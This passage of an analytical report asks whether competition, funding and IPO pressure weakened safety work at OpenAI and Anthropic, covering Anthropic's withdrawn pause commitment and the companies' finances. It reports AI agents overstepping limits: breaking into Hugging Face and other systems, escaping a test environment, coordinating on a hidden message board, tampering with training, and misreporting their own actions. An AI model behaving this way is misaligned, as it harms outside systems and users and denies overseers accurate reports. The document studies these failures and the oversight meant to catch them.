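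| Staff saw early signs in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not grasp what was happening | Probably, if OpenAI had used a longer halt to investigate |
| Agents exploited flaws in outside software that were unknown at the time | Perhaps, because more security testing might have found some of them |
| Training had rewarded some cheating and tampering | Yes, if researchers had reviewed the training before they ran the test |
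| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group | Yes, because staff could have checked these tasks first |

OpenAI does not name haste as a cause. The research model had no launch date, so nobody was rushing to release it. Running the same test for more days would probably have made things worse, because agents that reasoned more were more likely to find and use the message board.

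Weak safeguards explain more. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because by then the company had studied the incident and knew what to look for. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

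OpenAI says it left some protections off to measure what the models could really do. That is a good reason to leave off a filter that blocks hacking, but not a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, since such a monitor doesn't change the score. Monitoring uses compute, and OpenAI may have chosen to use its chips for something else. A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, because the company had enough for monitoring and, after the incident, made it compulsory for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools.

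Haste could have contributed in a less obvious way. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken over part of its systems, and a week's halt might have revealed the message board. Researchers also learned only afterwards that cheating had become more common during the model's training. But companies often fix a fault and restart quickly for reasons unrelated to competition, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't link the restart to a deadline or a rival. OpenAI was describing its own conduct, though, while it faced a lawsuit and prepared to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons not to blame its pace.

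The independent investigation was too narrow to establish whether haste was to blame. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's response. In July, METR had called for companies to log all such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

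Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also need to learn how to train models that stop when they reach a limit. An extra month of testing before a launch could show that a model does not stop, but would not correct that behavior.

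More incidents became public over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model. By late September the company had also disclosed that its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, and had targeted websites of two US government agencies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also reports more than 50 cases in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

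OpenAI was searching its records for misbehaviour and warned that it might find more, so the number of known incidents partly reflects how hard it looked and is not a reliable sign that safety declined. The incidents do show that testing before release offers limited protection when the models can do damage during the tests.

### What rivals had to do with it

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..."

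OpenAI would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the danger in the world had changed, publicly acknowledged that it was doing so, judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause despite these conditions.

The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw circumstances in which a competitor's behaviour would lead it to lower its own requirements. But the clause deals with safeguards, so it does not explain why testers had less time. It also applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, while the pressure that employees described in 2024 came from a launch date. OpenAI did not cite the clause to explain the Hugging Face incident.

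OpenAI's clause is unlikely to deter rivals the way the threat of a matching response does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rival that already ignores safeguards has little reason to fear that OpenAI will relax its own, especially if OpenAI promises to stay more careful than the rival.

Reports of the shortened tests in 2025 also point to competition. City AM wrote that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it comes from the outlet, not from a document showing that a manager cut a test because of a rival.

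OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In internal tests, the model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and had used outside tools without permission. OpenAI had a competitive reason to hurry, because Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

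Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an explanation unrelated to competitors: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model showed less of the "laziness" of earlier ones but was worse at staying within its instructions. This is a safety-performance trade-off, in which making a model more capable also makes it harder to keep safe. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a similar case, because OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent.

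The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay while a rival moves ahead. It is less clear that the company would have done so a year earlier. By September it had spent two months explaining break-ins. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and planned to further train the model underlying the cancelled one.

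### David Robinson's resignation

Within a week of the cancellation, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He mainly criticized its practice of releasing a model, finding its faults in use and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

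OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The cancelled release and that summer's training pause support this. When OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in late August, its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold. But OpenAI had stopped that training after its safeguards failed, which is close to the pattern Robinson was criticising.

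Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches. He was also making a public case with the help of a public relations firm, as Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes. The published extracts from his essay give his judgement of how careful the company was, but do not compare testing times between models.

He was one of several senior people to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. OpenAI lost experience when they left, but the departures don't show whether its safety staff as a whole grew or shrank.

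Robinson's explanation also differs from the usual one about a race, because he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. A company with that culture might take the same risks without competitors. Competition could still make the culture worse by rewarding the most confident company with customers and investment. Robinson thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. But if he is right about the culture, slowing every developer down would give OpenAI more time for safety work without ensuring that it used the time well.

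## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about the effect of competition. In February 2026 it withdrew a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, and gave other developers' conduct as a main reason.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework of this kind. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a specified level of ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined,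 because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready in time.

Anthropic first switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, automated filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons. The safeguards proved feasible, so Anthropic did not have to pause at this step.

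The promise also had an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

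### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the language that implied a pause. Some demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

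Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to explain its decisions. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on and can change. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and any riskier ones that only its staff use. In the report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks. If that explanation depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

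Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In version 3.0, a highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

None of these commitments specifies how much staff, compute or time should go to safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Outsiders could have checked that kind of promise more easily than a general intention to be careful.

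An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay development because of what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
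| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close rival that is careless or whose safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, which is the one that most concerns people worried about a race.

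These rules resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That strategy can fail if firms learn of each other's progress too late, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 said explicitly that the company could pause even when the appendix did not require it to, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also narrows guaranteed access to the complete report within the company, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.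 It says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which is weaker than the 2023 commitment.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the change has four premises.

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer paused to work on safeguards, others would keep training and releasing models with weaker protection.
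3. The developers with the weakest protection would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.

Anthropic concludes that a pause by only one developer could make the world less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real. But a single company can also cause a lot of harm on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, and more caution there could have prevented the attack whatever other developers were doing. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe somewhat. The model assumes that all labs are equally careful, though, so it cannot show what happens when a careful developer gives up its place to a careless one.

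It is plausible that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet rivals have followed Anthropic before. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counts as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have paused too. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to act.

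The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that the least careful developers would set the pace. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind could take years. Its post cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", even for a company willing to pay for it. A developer that waited for that security would probably fall far behind, while one that stopped for a month to repair its monitoring might lose very little. Anthropic's argument does not distinguish between these cases.

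The claim about lost influence has some support, since researchers need access to strong models to study their dangers. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, qualifies it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that his strategy of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company puts pressure on others to copy its practices, works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that wants influence therefore has a reason to take the lead, even though doing so intensifies the race it is trying to make safer.

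The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if several do, none of them will pause. When he resigned on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said that this was happening. In his statement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

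Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, according to the Greek news site insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. He believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best and that its current models posed little risk, but that it did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent AI.

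Coxon's account supports the claim that competition shapes decisions at Anthropic, and he has no reason to defend the company. But he did not work in safety, and his statement does not describe any test that Anthropic shortened or team that it cut.

If no company can stop alone, binding rules are the obvious remedy. Williams and Freund argue that by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for them. In October, Amodei answered a similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In the reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and had wanted a stronger version. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place".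 Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled both better.

### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He gives the company credit for admitting the change before it broke the old rules in practice. Other critics concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless.

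A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is hard, because a company needs no promise to do what it can do easily. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek myth, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens when he most wants to.

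The timing of the change supports the critics. One of the old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a detailed case for how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the policy did not require the full case.

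The old policy probably changed Anthropic's behaviour when compliance was affordable. The company says that the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to build better classifiers, and the classifiers exist. It also says that it could apply ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Nobody knows whether the policy would have changed its behaviour if compliance had been much more expensive, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before that happened.

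Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first but later preferred it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. The old rules also discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of what a company will do than a promise it will not keep. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports.

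### Whether the thresholds were too vague

Besides competition, Anthropic's reasons included thresholds that had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This problem is partly due to fast releases, because a slower developer would still be using the model it had studied.

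The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic added it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, merged the parts in version 3.0 and revised it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. By July 2026, a model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counted as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

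In November METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so even with that access METR could not say whether the speed-up was well below Anthropic's threshold or well above it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

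Vague thresholds alone do not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If it could not, it was supposed to apply the stricter safeguards, and it says it did so in uncertain cases. If vague thresholds had been its only concern, Anthropic could have rewritten them and kept the pause.

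The impossibility of the safeguards is a better explanation, but it also depends on competition, because a developer with no close rival could wait until the safeguards existed. Anthropic writes in its appendix that, with a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong argument for safety. This is unusually direct evidence for the claim about racing, because a developer is describing how it would behave with weaker competition, but it is only a statement of intent. Competition is also a more flattering reason for Anthropic to give than lost revenue, because it puts much of the blame on others.

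### Whether safety work fell

The withdrawn promise concerned future models, and Anthropic could weaken it without reducing its current safety work. Its progress on the roadmap suggests that this work continued. In February it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

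Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers against biological and chemical weapons that the company had not noticed earlier. A gap that long must have begun by September 2025, when the promise to pause was still in force. The change in February therefore cannot have caused the failure, and the old policy had not ensured that its most important safeguard worked.

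Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then updated its review based on changes that Anthropic was expected to make, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect.

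METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of the August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

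This matters for the argument against Anthropic pausing alone, which assumes that Anthropic's care makes its models safer than those that would replace them. If the risk is low mainly because the models are still limited, it could rise quickly as they improve. However, METR's review does not compare Anthropic with its rivals, so Anthropic could have serious weaknesses and still be more careful than they are.

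Competition also limits the openness that was supposed to make up for the lost promise. Anthropic removed much from METR's November report on the speed of its research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

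There is good evidence that competition led Anthropic to promise less, but no clear evidence that it led the company to do less safety work between February and November. The most direct test would be to compare figures for safety staff or compute from before and after the change, but Anthropic has not published them.

### A pause by choice

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its staff could use a newly trained model to research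 future ones.

Amodei said the delays were costly, but investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The decision shows that a leading developer can accept at least a short delay alone. It is weaker evidence that one would accept the open-ended pause that the 2023 policy could have required, and it is too recent to show whether rivals will use the six weeks to get ahead. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no particular safety problem had prompted it, so Anthropic can decide for itself when to end it.

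## Funding rounds and stock listings at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days when it announced its pause. Critics had warned that a listing would make such decisions harder, because investors who had paid for fast growth would punish a delay. Outside money could also speed up releases in less visible ways. Investors can attach conditions to their payments, and a company can sign compute contracts that it can pay for only if revenue rises. Employees who own shares may resist anything that lowers the share price.

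### What the two companies raised

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led OpenAI's main funding round of 2025, which was worth up to $40 billion. Reported sizes for the next round differ because OpenAI announced $110 billion in February 2026 and then added more investors. When the round closed in March, OpenAI had raised $122 billion, and investors valued the company at $852 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also told staff that the round had raised $122 billion, according to Financial Express.

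Anthropic's valuation started lower than OpenAI's and rose faster. Investors valued Anthropic at about $180 billion in late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026) gives a valuation of $380 billion by April 2026. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. About $15 billion of this came from earlier pledges by cloud companies, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so the new money was closer to $50 billion.

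In November Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Several of these companies also sell chips or cloud computing to Anthropic, so part of their investment will come back to them as payment.

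### Prices that assume fast growth

Before the IPO, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that this was based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, more than forty times the revenue of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which would still have to almost triple to meet the forecast.

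Anthropic linked this growth to frequent releases, writing in a draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, that new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Its executives also told investors that better models would let it keep charging premium prices, Wealth Professional reported in *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*.

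Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the public version of the prospectus. He thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose business to rivals if it fails. Dario Amodei wants the industry to approach a similar ability slowly. He called for a slower pace in September, and ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, explaining that he had mainly meant models that could soon automate AI research completely. Investors are therefore paying for progress towards the kind of model that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

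Anthropic's business may depend less on its most powerful models than its executives suggested. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". Businesses were already spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper model released in late July, than on the more powerful Fable. If that continues, Anthropic could hold back its strongest model for some months and lose only part of its growth.

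Investors react when growth slows. After Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, its executives briefed major investors to calm their concerns, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. It spent about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue. Financial Express reports that the results disappointed shareholders, who had expected OpenAI to gain ground on Anthropic more quickly.

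These shareholders judged OpenAI against its closest rival, so funding pressure and rivalry were hard to tell apart. Analysts at Wedbush Securities described the two companies' listing plans as a race to the stock market, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). This evidence shows that investors want growth and that Anthropic expects new models to provide it, but not that either company released a particular model before it was ready.

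### Conditions attached to the money

SoftBank could cut the 2025 round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the change in October, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The condition set no deadline for releasing a model, so it gave OpenAI no direct reason to shorten testing.

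Outside investment could affect safety by changing how a company is controlled. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that under OpenAI's original structure, directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. SoftBank used half of a $40 billion investment to push OpenAI towards a more conventional structure, which may leave future directors less free to refuse a profitable release.

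Anthropic also has investors who pay in stages. Augment, which holds Anthropic shares, reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion in total and that some of the payments depend on milestones. How these payments affect speed depends on the milestones. A revenue target would reward faster releases, while a condition about regulatory approval or the delivery of data centres would have little to do with release speed.

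### Commitments to buy compute

Most of the money investors provide pays for compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and cloud capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told R&D World that frontier developers will need access to capital because training and running models has a large upfront cost, and that the stock market is well suited to providing that capital.

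Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $475 billion to about $901 billion, largely because they count different things at different dates.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, September 2026 | Planned spending on data centres and chips |
| $475 billion | Public filing, October 26 | Agreements for computing capacity over the next decade |
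| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, November 2 | All purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives the October figure and says that Anthropic cannot cancel most of the agreements. *Anthropic-IPO*, a German account of the first day of trading, puts the total at about $901 billion, with about $71 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $452 billion due by the end of 2030.

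Anthropic can easily meet the payments for the first year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, and the share sales brought the total to about $239 billion before fees. The later payments will be harder to meet, because the $452 billion averages $106 billion a year, more than one and a half times what Anthropic was earning at its third-quarter pace. It must grow a great deal or raise more money from investors who expect that growth.

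A company with fixed bills loses more by waiting to release a new model. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips it has rented are available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, it would owe SpaceX more than $4 billion over a six-week delay, whether or not it had a new model to sell. But it could use the chips in the meantime to serve customers with its existing models or to run safety tests, so the cost of the delay would be the extra income that the new model would have earned.

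Avoiding long contracts is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice and paid much more than it would have under long-term contracts. A compute shortage thus gives a developer a reason to sign large commitments, which give it a reason to keep revenue growing. The shortage can therefore add to the pressure for speed even at one of the best-supplied developers.

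OpenAI took on even larger commitments relative to its size. By December 2025 it had promised about $1.4 trillion for computing, roughly seventy times the annualised revenue it expected at the end of that year. It forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028. In spring 2026 it dropped Sora, its video-generation app, and Friar explained, "We need to make sure that our new model that's coming has enough compute." This is a documented case of a compute shortage changing OpenAI's plans, but Sora was a consumer product, and Friar did not mention safety work.

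Anthropic said that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research during a sample week in July 2026. At that share, an extra $1 billion of research compute would include about $60 million for safety work, but one week's figure cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that its returns were unclear and that the company had to divide limited funds among compute, skilled staff and safety.

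### What staff stand to lose

Employees with valuable shares have already helped reverse a decision by an AI company's board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him then resigned.

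The directors had the legal power to act against investors' wishes but could not use it in practice. This matters for safety because a board that cannot replace a chief executive may also be unable to stop a launch. But the dispute wasn't about a particular release, and staff may have supported Altman out of loyalty as well as financial interest.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each if the estimate excludes the seven co-founders, and at most about $17 million if it includes them. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to a year.

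Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Anthropic's founders have weakened their own incentive to protect the share price by pledging 80 percent of their equity to charity. A fall in the price would still shrink those donations, and a founder who hopes to do good with the money might care about that almost as much. So far, the concern about staff shares at Anthropic rests only on the incentives they create, as there is no known case of employees opposing a delay in order to protect the share price.

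### OpenAI's decision to stay private

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to US regulators. Anthropic had done the same a week earlier and said that going ahead would depend on market conditions and other factors (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had not chosen a date either, and said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

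Altman first cited safety concerns as a reason to wait in an interview published on 12 September, in which he ruled out a 2026 listing and said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". By then OpenAI had been moving towards a delay for months. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls a June report that the company was leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was how SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and then quickly tumbled. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date if business improved.

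Safety therefore explains at most why OpenAI completely ruled out a stock listing in 2026. The company also had commercial reasons to wait, including its disappointing second quarter, and did not urgently need the money. At that quarter's rate of loss, $122 billion would last about two and a half years.

Altman's explanation is still useful evidence of what he expected from public shareholders. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He was happy to work on safety "as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He would have little reason to say this if he thought a listing made no difference to such decisions. OpenAI still had private investors to satisfy, and Hürriyet Daily News reported that the company was in talks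 to raise more money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion.

### Who controls Anthropic

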